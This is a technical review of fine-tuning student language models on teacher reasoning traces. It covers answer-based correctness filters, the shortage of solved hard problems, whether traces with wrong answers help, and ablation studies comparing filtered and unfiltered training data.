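# Fine-tuning language models on imperfect reasoning traces for hard problems: what helps, what to filter out, and when correct solutions are needed

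## Reasoning traces, fine-tuning and the shortage of checked solutions to hard problems

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its final answer. For a mathematics problem, it includes definitions, cases, calculations, and often attempts that the model starts and then drops. Developers use these traces in a practice called distillation. They have one model, the teacher, write out solutions to many problems, and then train another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student is usually smaller or weaker than the teacher.

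Teacher models make most of their mistakes on the hardest problems. Developers normally throw away every trace that ends in a wrong answer, which can leave them with little or nothing to train on for hard problems.

### How a teacher's traces train a student

The Chinese company DeepSeek made long reasoning traces familiar through its model R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a prompt that tells the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. They trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning in which the model wrote its own attempts and a program rewarded those with a correct final answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest in which every answer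 is a number, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In one trace, the model starts squaring an equation to clear its roots, then stops partway and returns to the original equation. False starts like this are common in reasoning traces. DeepSeek later distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models.

Distillation of this kind works by supervised fine-tuning. The student already has general language ability from earlier training. It now receives a problem $x$ together with the teacher's text $y$, and training adjusts the student's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token of $y$ (a token is a word or a piece of one). Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, treat $y$ as a trace followed by a final answer. The quantity that training minimises,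 averaged over all the examples, is

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token $y_t$ after the problem and all the earlier tokens. The sum runs over the trace and the answer alike. No term in it depends on whether the text is true, so if developers want the student to imitate only correct reasoning, they have to see to it when they choose the texts.

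### The correctness filter

Developers usually choose traces with a correctness filter, which most papers call rejection sampling. The teacher model attempts each problem several times. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with an answer key, and the developers keep the attempts that match. For programming problems, tests replace the answer key.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) was an early project to rebuild R1's training data in public. The team had R1 write 800,000 traces for 400,000 problems, mostly two per problem. At least one attempt matched the answer key on 55% of the problems, which left 220,000 problems in the filtered data set. Some of the others were rejected because the key was empty or in a form that the checking program could not read. When the team had a second language model compare the answers on some of the rejected problems, it recovered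 28,000 of them.

The usual measure of success under repeated sampling is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives the standard estimate for a single problem. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include a correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 0.45. A problem with no correct attempts scores zero for every k, and the filter then has nothing to keep.

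### Right answers, valid traces and checked traces

Papers often describe a trace that passes the filter as "correct" or "verified". *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), which presents a method for generating training problems, defines a verified trace as one whose final answer matches the key. This usage doesn't distinguish between three properties, and a trace can have some of them without the others. Its final answer may be correct. It may be valid, meaning that every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, regardless of the final answer. And a person or program may have checked it, either for its answer alone or for its steps as well.

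An invented problem shows the difference. A room measures 3 metres by 6 metres, carpet costs 10 dollars a square metre, and delivery costs 25 dollars. The correct total is 205 dollars. Four faulty traces might run as follows.

| Trace | Working | Answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18 square metres; 18 × 10 = 180; 180 + 25 = 205 | 205 | Adds up the sides instead of finding the area |
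| B | 3 × 6 = 18; 18 × 10 = 180; 180 + 25 = 215 | 215 | Slip in the last sum |
| C | 3 × 6 = 16; 16 × 10 = 160; 160 + 25 = 185 | 185 | Slip in the first line |
| D | 3 × 6 = 18; "the standard waste allowance is 10%", so 19.8; 19.8 × 10 = 198; 198 + 25 = 223 | 223 | Made-up rule |

A correctness filter keeps A and discards the rest. But a student that learned the method in A would calculate the area of a 4-by-6 metre room as 20 square metres instead of 24. B uses the right method but contains one arithmetic error.

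B, C and D are wrong-answer traces with different kinds of fault. B contains a local error, because no later step uses the incorrect result. C contains a propagating error, because its second and third lines do correct arithmetic on a wrong number. D contains a fabrication, which is an invented fact, formula, lemma or intermediate result. This one also propagates, since the later lines build on it. An unverified trace is one that nobody has checked, so it could be like any of these four or have no faults.

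Real models do produce traces like A, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In an example from *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a model counts the ways to choose a programme of four courses. It splits the problem into three cases, two of which the researchers mark as duplicate counts, but still gets the correct total, 9. The researchers also read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teacher models. They judged four of one teacher's right-answer traces and two of the other's to be fundamentally flawed. They attributed the wrong answers to minor problems in six of one teacher's traces and seven of the other's.

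Those samples are tiny, and larger ones give lower rates. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a genuine error. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, reports low scores for the reasoning in 66 of 996 right-answer traces (6.6%). In *HEAL*, a study of distillation on hard problems, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 audit 30 ordinary right-answer traces, and it classed one as invalid. By contrast, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that only 59.5% of answers from OpenAI's o3 contained a correct proof, although o3 found the right final answer about as often as its rivals.

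This spread comes partly from differences in the models and problems, and partly from the graders' standards. Yeadon and colleagues did not count missing justifications or abandoned approaches as errors, though someone grading a proof would count the first as an error. For hard problems and recent models, their figure of about one in six is probably the best guide to how many right-answer traces contain a false step.

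Their labelling also shows why developers settle for checking final answers. Physicists and a pair of language models labelled the traces independently. On the traces both covered, they agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. When both named the first false step, they picked the same one only about half the time.

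### Why checked traces run out on hard problems

For training data, a problem is hard when the student, and often the teacher too, rarely or never solves it in repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model, as a teacher and found that it produced no correct trace in 64 attempts on about 13% of hard problems from AIME 2025. The exam has only 30 problems, so this is four problems at most and the percentage is rough. A filter that keeps only correct traces will keep solutions to easy and medium problems, but the student never sees a solution to the problems it might learn most from. Zhang and colleagues call this the "teacher ceiling".

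More attempts at each training problem help only slightly. When they increased the number from 30 to 128, one student's average score across five benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 50.8%. Their remedy is to give the teacher hints based on the known answer. *MagicBeanStalk* instead tries several teachers in turn and discards a problem only when all of them fail.

The gap is much wider with smaller models. *LatentRevise* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed all 32 attempts on 46.6% of the problems in a mathematics training set, and a model with 8 billion parameters did so on 25.8%. Reinforcement learning doesn't get around the shortage, because if every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt earns the same reward and the training has nothing to reinforce. *Off-Context GRPO* isolates 595 such problems, on which all 64 attempts failed, from the training portion of MATH,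 a widely used set of competition problems.

These counts depend on the model and the number of attempts it is given, and a model that fails a problem six times may still be able to solve it. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) took problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that small open models had failed in six random attempts. They ran the models six more times without randomness, slightly altering the models' internal state in five of the runs. These runs solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the failed problems, depending on the model and the problem set. They stress that the unaltered model would not necessarily reach those solutions in ordinary use.

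The choice of teacher and tools matters even more. *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, both smaller than Qwen3-32B, and let them run Python code. Both models answered every AIME 2025 problem correctly by majority vote over 16 attempts. A stronger teacher can therefore supply traces that a weaker one cannot, but a developer already working with the best available model has no stronger teacher to use.

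Other problems lack a usable answer key. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a search for mathematics problems in web documents. The developers extracted about 980 million problems, of which about 78 million were at competition level, and ended with about 1 million that had solutions. Much of that loss came from stages that removed easy or garbled problems, not from missing keys, but the last stage alone cut 29 million problems to 1 million.

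Developers can create an answer key for problems that lack one. Du and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b solve each problem 16 times. They used its most common answer as the key if the web forum the problem came from gave no answer, or if none of the 16 attempts agreed with the forum's. When they checked such replacements by hand, they found the most common answer more reliable than the forum's. But the method is weakest on hard problems, where traces are already scarce. If the model tends to make the same mistake on a hard problem, its wrong answer becomes the key, and the filter keeps traces with that answer and discards any that got the problem right.

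Expert-written answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for testing frontier models, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

Proofs can't be checked by matching a final answer, because a problem that begins "show that" already states its conclusion, and good and bad attempts both end with it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that rewards for correct final answers do not apply to theorem proving for this reason, and that open problems have no known solution to compare with. Du and colleagues removed proof problems from their data.

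### The discarded traces

This shortage has led researchers to ask whether traces that developers throw away or cannot check can improve a student on hard problems. If they can, developers still need a way to decide which traces to remove without an answer key. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites evidence that filtering by final answer is not sufficient on its own, and that selecting traces for the relevance and coherence of their steps brings further gains.

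Most experiments on the subject train students on traces known to be wrong, which is a harsher test than training on unverified ones. If a teacher solves a problem in 20 of 64 attempts, about 31% of its unfiltered traces will have correct answers. If students improve after training only on the wrong traces, the unfiltered traces should help them at least as much. But harm from training only on wrong traces wouldn't show that unfiltered traces are harmful too.

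The experiments' conditions are also more favorable than the real situation. Chandra and colleagues drew 64 solutions to each problem and, where they could, picked one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong one. Many of their wrong-answer traces therefore come from problems the teacher can solve, and may be nearly correct. When a teacher fails on every attempt, as Qwen3-32B did on those AIME problems, all of its unverified traces have wrong answers and may contain more serious mistakes.

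## What the training objective predicts about wrong traces

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on every token of a trace, so a trace with a wrong answer can still teach many correct steps. Grouping the tokens into steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$ makes this visible. The loss for one trace is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \ell_i(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

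where each $\ell_i$ is the sum of the token losses within step $i$. Training follows the gradient of this loss, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Each step is therefore a separate lesson in what to write next, given the problem and the text so far. A sound step has the same term in the loss whether the trace goes on to a right answer or a wrong one. The final answer adds one more term, usually a few tokens out of thousands.

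If the student already gives a step a probability near 1, training on that step barely changes the parameters. A mistake the student would not have made itself has a low probability, so it can change the parameters more than its length suggests.

### A 40-step trace with an error at step 30

Suppose a trace has 40 steps and step 30 is false. If the error is local, meaning no later step uses the false result, the other 39 steps are sound and the final answer is probably right, so a correctness filter keeps the trace. If the error propagates through the last ten steps, the answer is probably wrong, and the filter discards 29 sound steps along with the 11 bad ones.

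The ten later steps may each follow correctly from the line before, as in trace C of the carpet example, but the trace now pairs the problem with numbers that don't belong to it. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, suggest why this matters. A model predicts each token from many earlier ones, so when one earlier number is wrong, the others can outweigh it, but after a propagating error, all the later text is unreliable. In their arithmetic experiments, fine-tuned models tolerated very high rates of local errors but struggled with lower rates of propagating ones.

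A student that sees enough local errors may also learn to write steps that have no bearing on its answer. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small models on sums with one intermediate step. In some of the examples, they replaced a number in that step with a random one but left the final answer unchanged. When such errors were rare, the models calculated the answer from the intermediate step. Above a critical rate, they calculated it directly from the problem and ignored the step they had just written.

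### The mixture formula

Chandra and colleagues describe a set of traces as a mixture of good and bad steps:

$$P_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \lambda P_c(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_e(y \mid x)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the proportion of correct steps, $P_c$ is the distribution of correct steps, and $P_e$ is the distribution of incorrect steps. In the 40-step example, $\lambda$ is 0.975 for the trace with the local error and 0.725 for the trace with the propagating error. The paper argues that right-answer and wrong-answer traces are both mixtures of $P_c$ and $P_e$, so a wrong answer does not mean $\lambda$ is zero.

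The formula is only a sketch. It doesn't account for the order of steps, so 11 bad steps at the end of a trace count the same as 11 scattered through it. It also leaves out dependence between steps, although an error propagates when one false step makes the next more likely to be false. It gives the last step no special importance, even though a test of final answers depends on that step. The notation is also loose. Since $y$ stands for a whole trace, the formula taken literally would treat each trace as entirely good or entirely bad.

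A student can do better than the mixture it learned from. By the formula, a student that copied the mixture exactly, choosing each step independently, would get through 40 steps without a bad one about 36% of the time at $\lambda = 0.975$, and about three times in a million at $\lambda = 0.725$. But Chandra and colleagues tested their students with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. If most traces continue correctly from some point and the others go wrong in different ways, the correct continuation is still the most probable one. If the teacher makes the same mistake often enough, that mistake becomes the most probable continuation. Scattered errors should therefore do less harm than repeated ones, and a teacher that fails a problem on all 64 attempts may well be repeating the same mistake.

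### Five explanations of why wrong traces might help

When a student improves after training on wrong traces, the sound steps in those traces are only one possible reason. The table lists five, each with a result that would favor it. More than one could be true.

| Explanation | Result that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Many of the steps are sound | Gains shrink as the share of sound steps falls, with the writing style and the problems unchanged |
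| The text is close to what the student already writes | Rewording a trace changes the gains even though its content stays the same |
| Wrong traces cover harder problems | The advantage disappears when right and wrong traces cover the same problems |
| The student learns the form of long reasoning | A few traces with the right layout and nonsensical content work about as well |
| Wrong traces reduce overfitting | Gains are largest on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and other ways of limiting overfitting produce them too |

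Chandra and colleagues suggest that wrong traces help because they contain sound steps and are close to what the student model would write itself. Closeness could explain why training on a model's wrong traces sometimes helps more than training on a person's correct solutions, and their students did improve when a model reworded the human solutions. But closeness can't explain much of the difference between right and wrong traces from the same teacher, because both were about equally predictable to their student. It also can't explain why accuracy fell when they mixed in thoroughly flawed traces that were just as predictable.

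Traces closer to the student's own distribution also don't always train it better. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on traces from 11 teachers. They measured surprisal, the negative log-probability that the student gives a token before training. For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, traces from Magistral-Small had a lower average surprisal than traces from Qwen-3-8B (0.55 against 0.65), but led to a lower average score on four mathematics benchmarks (47.6% against 52.0%). Traces from GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher average surprisal (1.36) and led to a score of only 42.7%.

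The best traces contained tokens that the student gave a low probability but still ranked near the top of its candidates. Yang and colleagues measure this by dividing the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals, where a lower ratio is better. The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later performance. It needs no answer key, so developers could calculate it for unverified traces, but it doesn't measure whether the steps are true.

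If keeping wrong traces helps the student, coverage is the easiest explanation to overlook. A data set that keeps wrong traces will contain more hard problems than one that drops them, so the student might gain from the extra problems and not from the errors. An experiment can rule this out by using the same problems in both data sets, but only for problems that the teacher sometimes solves, because the data set without wrong traces needs a correct trace for each problem.

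The most striking evidence that form matters comes from *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026), which fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on eight three-line traces, each presenting three random numbers as a sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning with checked answers on GSM8K, the model solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 35.0% for a model that had only the reinforcement learning. Starting instead with fine-tuning on the full set of correct GSM8K solutions led to 60.7%, and starting with eight traces with correct sums led to 60.9%. The lower score with correct sums suggests that chance accounts for some of the nonsense traces' lead, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap to 35.0%.

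When models were trained only by imitation, the form of the traces did not make up for bad reasoning. In the same study, average accuracy without reinforcement learning fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted GSM8K traces rose from zero to 100%. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports a result more favorable to the form explanation. Models trained from scratch on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and generalized better to unfamiliar tasks. However, those were formal traces imitating a solver, not ordinary mathematical prose.

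Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Mistakes* that training on wrong traces reduces overfitting. They report that students trained only on wrong traces usually improved more on subjects outside their training than students trained only on right ones. The loss on wrong traces also fell more slowly, and the students' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, rose by about 36%. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of ways a trace can go wrong. That explanation is doubtful for their mathematics data, because a language model they used to sort 3,660 wrong traces into nine categories of error put 71% of them in a single category. The loss could also have fallen more slowly just because text containing errors is harder to predict.

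### Training against wrong traces

Some older work holds that developers should use wrong traces, but not train models to imitate them. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, start from the problem that traces with right answers can contain bad steps. In one of their examples, Betty has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet and receives 15 dollars from her parents and 30 from her grandparents. The trace multiplies 100 by 2 and gives 200 dollars as the amount Betty needs, then drops this and correctly concludes that she needs 5 more. Training a student model to imitate this trace makes the useless doubling more likely. The student may also learn to treat the doubling as a cue for the valid step that follows, an error that imitation learning researchers call causal confusion.

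To test this, they took right-answer traces and inserted steps that usually led the model to wrong answers, while keeping the correct endings. A student trained on the result did worse than the model that had written the traces, and often produced more of these spurious steps. More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of distillation on medical questions, compares a model before and after distillation on 784 questions that it answered correctly both times. The error rate among steps with a clear verdict rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after distillation.

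Setlur and colleagues expect plain fine-tuning on wrong traces to make a student produce more errors, yet Chandra and colleagues report gains. The source of the traces may explain the difference. Setlur and colleagues sampled wrong traces from the student itself, after some initial training. Chandra and colleagues mostly used traces from a stronger model, whose failed attempts may still contain steps that the student could not have written.

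The alternative is contrastive training, which uses a wrong trace as an example of what to avoid. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes a right trace $y^+$ and a wrong trace $y^-$ for the same problem and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. This raises the probability of the right trace relative to the wrong one. Plain imitation would raise the probability of both.

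Imitating the 40-step trace with a propagating error encourages its 11 bad steps. DPO applied to the whole trace discourages those steps, but it also discourages the 29 good ones. Setlur and colleagues found that this standard version of DPO did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

Their solution is to give each step its own credit. Let $Q_i$ be the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step $i$. The advantage of that step is $A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$, which developers can estimate by sampling continuations. If 8 in 10 continuations succeed from step 29 but only 1 in 10 from step 30, then step 30 has an advantage of −0.7. In the ideal version of the method, the two texts in a pair share the first 29 steps and differ only at step 30. They mostly used a cruder version, which cuts off the wrong trace at its worst step and pairs what remains with a right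 solution. On GSM8K and MATH, this worked about as well as having eight times as much synthetic data, while adding the student's own right-answer traces was only as effective as doubling the data.

Penalizing wrong traces can help even when there are no right traces to compare them with. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning that only penalized wrong answers improved pass@k for every k up to 256. Rewarding only right answers improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k, because the model's attempts became less varied. The choice of wrong answer matters too. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that plausible near-misses were the most influential negative examples on multiple-choice questions.

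All of these methods require labels showing which answers are wrong, so they can't be used on unverified traces. Per-step credit also requires some of the continuations to succeed. If they all fail, every $Q_i$ is zero and step 30 gets the same credit as step 3. Plain imitation has neither requirement, so it can still be used on the hardest problems.

### Theory on noisy traces and imperfect verifiers

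Learning theory has more results on error-free traces than on wrong ones. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that longer traces do not require more training examples when the traces are error-free, and it lists noisy traces among the open extensions. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), which appeared four months later, also assumes error-free traces.

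*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares imitating $n$ correct traces with having a verifier score $n$ of the model's own attempts. If the model may write up to $H$ tokens, the shortfall from the best achievable performance can be as large as about $H/\sqrt{n}$ for imitation, but only about $H/n$ with a verifier. When $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, imitation falls behind by a margin that grows as $\sqrt{H}$. The proof assumes that the model's attempts vary widely in quality and that a fair share of them are better than average. All the imitated traces are correct, so the result doesn't show whether to keep wrong ones. It does imply that using an answer key only to filter traces wastes much of its value.

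Without an answer key, developers may have to rely on a verifier that makes mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear regression, where a model repeatedly generates data, a verifier discards some of it, and the model retrains on the rest. Filtering reduces random error but can add the verifier's own bias. Early rounds can therefore improve the model, but over many rounds its estimate converges to the verifier's built-in estimate, whether or not that is correct. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to. Reasoning traces are far more complicated than regression data, but there too, if a verifier consistently accepts one kind of false step, filtering more traces with it will not remove that error.

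Developers could instead train a verifier to judge individual steps. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives bounds on how many examples this takes when each faulty trace is labeled with its first false step. Such labels are hard to get right, as the disagreements between graders in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues showed.

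## Evidence from building large datasets with and without a correctness filter

Discarding traces with wrong answers is still common practice. *MMFineReason* (2026), which presents 1.8 million reasoning traces for problems with images, reports that this step removed about 20% of the data. But some teams have trained one student model with the filter and another without it before deciding what to keep. This kind of test, which removes one component of a method and measures what changes, is called an ablation.

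### Three teams that scored higher without the filter

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions to about 29,000 competitive programming questions. Part of this collection came with tests for checking the code. The team used that part to fine-tune the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three ways: on all the solutions, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed. The scores below are pass@1 percentages, averaged over repeated runs.

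| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Keeping only failed solutions cut the data by two-thirds and lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 1.8 points. Keeping only passing solutions cut the data by the same amount but lowered the score by 7.1 points, so most of that loss can't come from having fewer examples.

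It is less certain that training on failed solutions works better than training on passing ones. Ahmad and colleagues tested on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, so the 5.3-point lead for failed solutions amounts to about 15 problems, and on CodeContests the lead was only 0.19 points. It is safer to conclude that the student model learned at least as much from code that failed as from code that passed.

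Some of the passing code was probably wrong too. To save computation, Ahmad and colleagues ran at most 50 tests per problem, although each problem had an average of 193 automatically generated tests. Hugging Face found a bigger problem with the short public tests from Codeforces, a contest website. For seven problems, it submitted R1 solutions that had passed every public test, and all seven failed the site's full tests.

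In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training sets for mathematics, code and science. To compare filters, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied each filter separately, and drew 31,600 examples from the answers that remained. They also made two unfiltered sets, one with 31,600 answers picked at random and one with all 63,200. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

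With mathematics data, the student scored 41.9 after training on all the answers, 41.6 after training on a random half, and 40.0 after training on only the answers that a GPT model checked and approved. The standard errors are 0.4 or 0.5, so the 1.6-point gap between the random and filtered sets is about two and a half standard errors of the difference. The gap is probably real, though the checker's mistakes may have contributed to it. Other filters, such as keeping the shortest answers or removing those not in English, also did worse than random selection.

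The best filter for code was a classifier trained to tell R1's answers from those of a weaker model, and the best for science was a rule that kept the longest answers. Neither checked whether the answers were correct, and both did about as well as keeping everything. Guha and colleagues had filtered answers for correctness in an earlier data set, but they dropped the step from their final one because the benefit was too small to justify losing the data. The final set contains 1.2 million examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025.

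In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much wider gap, but from far less data. To make a reasoning model write less, they had it attempt 1,000 difficult problems, shortened its traces on the easier ones, and fine-tuned it on the results. After training on all 1,000 traces, the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), compared with 43.3% and 33.3% after training on only the 421 correct traces.

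Both benchmarks have 30 problems, so these gaps are 15 problems solved against 13, and 16 against 10. The paper describes averaging over 16 attempts at each problem, but every score in this ablation is a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests one attempt per problem. In that case, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 13 percentage points.

The ablation is very weak evidence about filtering, partly because scores for what appears to be the same model vary so much within the paper. The main results give the full method 59.4% on AIME 2025 and 32.7% on HMMT. That HMMT score is 20 points below the unfiltered score in the ablation and slightly below the filtered one. The model had also scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 before any of this training, so both sets of traces made it worse on that benchmark.

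Fan and colleagues report that the correctness filter mostly removed long traces on hard problems. The lengths of the 1,000 traces had a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens, compared with 8,300 for the correct ones.

### How a filter changes the difficulty of the data

An invented example shows why this happens. A teacher attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, once each. It solves 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, writing 4,000 tokens per easy problem and 16,000 per hard one.

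| Training data | Traces | Share on hard problems | Average length | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 200 | 50% | 10,000 | 2.00 million |
| Correct only | 100 | 10% | 5,200 | 0.52 million |
| Wrong only | 100 | 90% | 14,800 | 1.48 million |

The filter has halved the number of traces, removed about three-quarters of the text, and reduced the share of hard problems from 50% to 10%. If a student trained on the correct traces then does worse, any of these changes could be the reason. Comparing the 100 correct traces with the 100 wrong ones removes only the difference in number, since the wrong set has nine times as many traces on hard problems and almost three times as much text.

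More attempts don't fix the imbalance. If the teacher succeeds at rates $p_e$ and $p_h$ on equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the expected share of hard traces after filtering is

$$\frac{p_h}{p_e + p_h}$$

however many times it tries each one. With 16 attempts at each problem, the developer would have at least one correct trace for about 81 of the 100 hard problems, instead of about 10. But there would be 1,440 correct traces on easy problems and 160 on hard ones, so the hard share would still be 10%.

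When Ahmad and colleagues investigated their result, they found that the failed solutions came from harder questions than the passing ones. They had noticed earlier in the project that R1 produced far more working solutions to easy and medium questions than to hard ones, so they had generated extra solutions to about 4,500 hard questions. Filtering by tests would have partly undone this correction.

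Ablations like these therefore show whether filtering is worthwhile for a developer with a given teacher and pool of traces. They can't establish that the errors themselves help, or even that they are harmless, because the filter changes so much else. That would require comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same problems. The students' scores also depend only on final answers and test results, so these experiments wouldn't detect reasoning that got worse while the answers didn't.

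Older work suggests how much difficulty alone matters. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a set of filtered solutions to MATH problems. The filter left no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original training set, but they accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions.

Tong and colleagues kept the correctness filter and changed how often the teacher tried each problem. In one version, the teacher kept trying until it had 40 correct solutions to every problem. In another, it collected more correct solutions to hard problems than to easy ones. Both sets, and an ordinary filtered set made for comparison, had about 590,000 examples. The set weighted towards hard problems raised Llama3-8B's average on six benchmarks from 35.2% to 39.7%, and Mistral-7B's from 34.3% to 38.8%. Two models that were already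 stronger at mathematics gained only about one point.

All the generated solutions in these sets had correct answers, so the change in difficulty raised scores by up to 4.5 points without any change in correctness. On LiveCodeBench, models trained on failed solutions scored 5.3 points higher than models trained on passing ones. The benchmarks are too different for an exact comparison, but difficulty could plausibly explain most of that gap.

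This remedy takes a lot of compute, and it requires a teacher that sometimes solves the problem. Tong and colleagues generated about 150 million attempts, which was feasible because their teacher had only 7 billion parameters. They also found that adding a single correct solution for each neglected problem barely improved performance on MATH, so a hard problem seems to need many solutions before it helps.

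When the teacher rarely succeeds, there may be too few correct traces to collect. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a study of hard proof problems, describes a filtered set of 768 traces covering every problem the teacher could solve unaided. Training on these traces raised the student's number of high-scoring attempts from 20 to 29, but all were on the same five problems as before, and the student often failed to finish its answer.

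Choosing hard problems helps even when nobody filters the answers. Guha and colleagues tried keeping the questions that a model rated hardest, and also tried keeping those that drew the longest responses from a model. The best of these methods beat random selection by about 4% for mathematics and 6% for code, more than any answer filter achieved. A correctness filter instead shifts the data towards easy questions with short answers.

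### Rebalancing and the amount of data

Filtering can also remove too many easy examples. In *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), one model writes new mathematics problems with intended answers, and the student, Gemma-2-9b, attempts each problem 16 times. The team kept problems that the student solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and trained the student on every solution that matched the intended answer. A problem solved 14 times therefore contributed 14 examples, compared with two for a problem solved twice.

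Every solution had already passed an answer check, so the ablation tested the balance of the data, not the correctness filter. The team removed 75% of the solutions to problems that the student solved at least half the time. With 100,000 generated problems, this improved performance by 0.075%, too little to count as a gain. With 300,000 problems, it reduced the training data from 500,000 examples to 350,000, and performance fell.

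Havrilla and colleagues suggest that a large set already contains enough hard problems, so the easy examples do no harm and removing them only shrinks the dataset. A small set has fewer hard problems to offset the easy ones. The first result is too close to zero to really support the second half of this explanation.

Their experiment with fixed amounts of data gives clearer evidence. They kept one solution per problem and varied the average difficulty of the problems. With 32,768 examples, the student model scored over 2.5 points higher on MATH when it trained on problems it usually failed (an average success rate of about 20%) than on problems it usually solved (about 80%).

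The harder problems were also more likely to have a wrong intended answer. The team estimated this by having a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve the problems and counting how often its answer differed from the intended one. Some of these differences may be Gemini's own mistakes, especially on hard problems. Any solution that matches a wrong intended answer is also wrong, so the harder training sets probably contained more wrong solutions. Even so, the benefit of the extra difficulty seems to have outweighed the harm from the extra errors.

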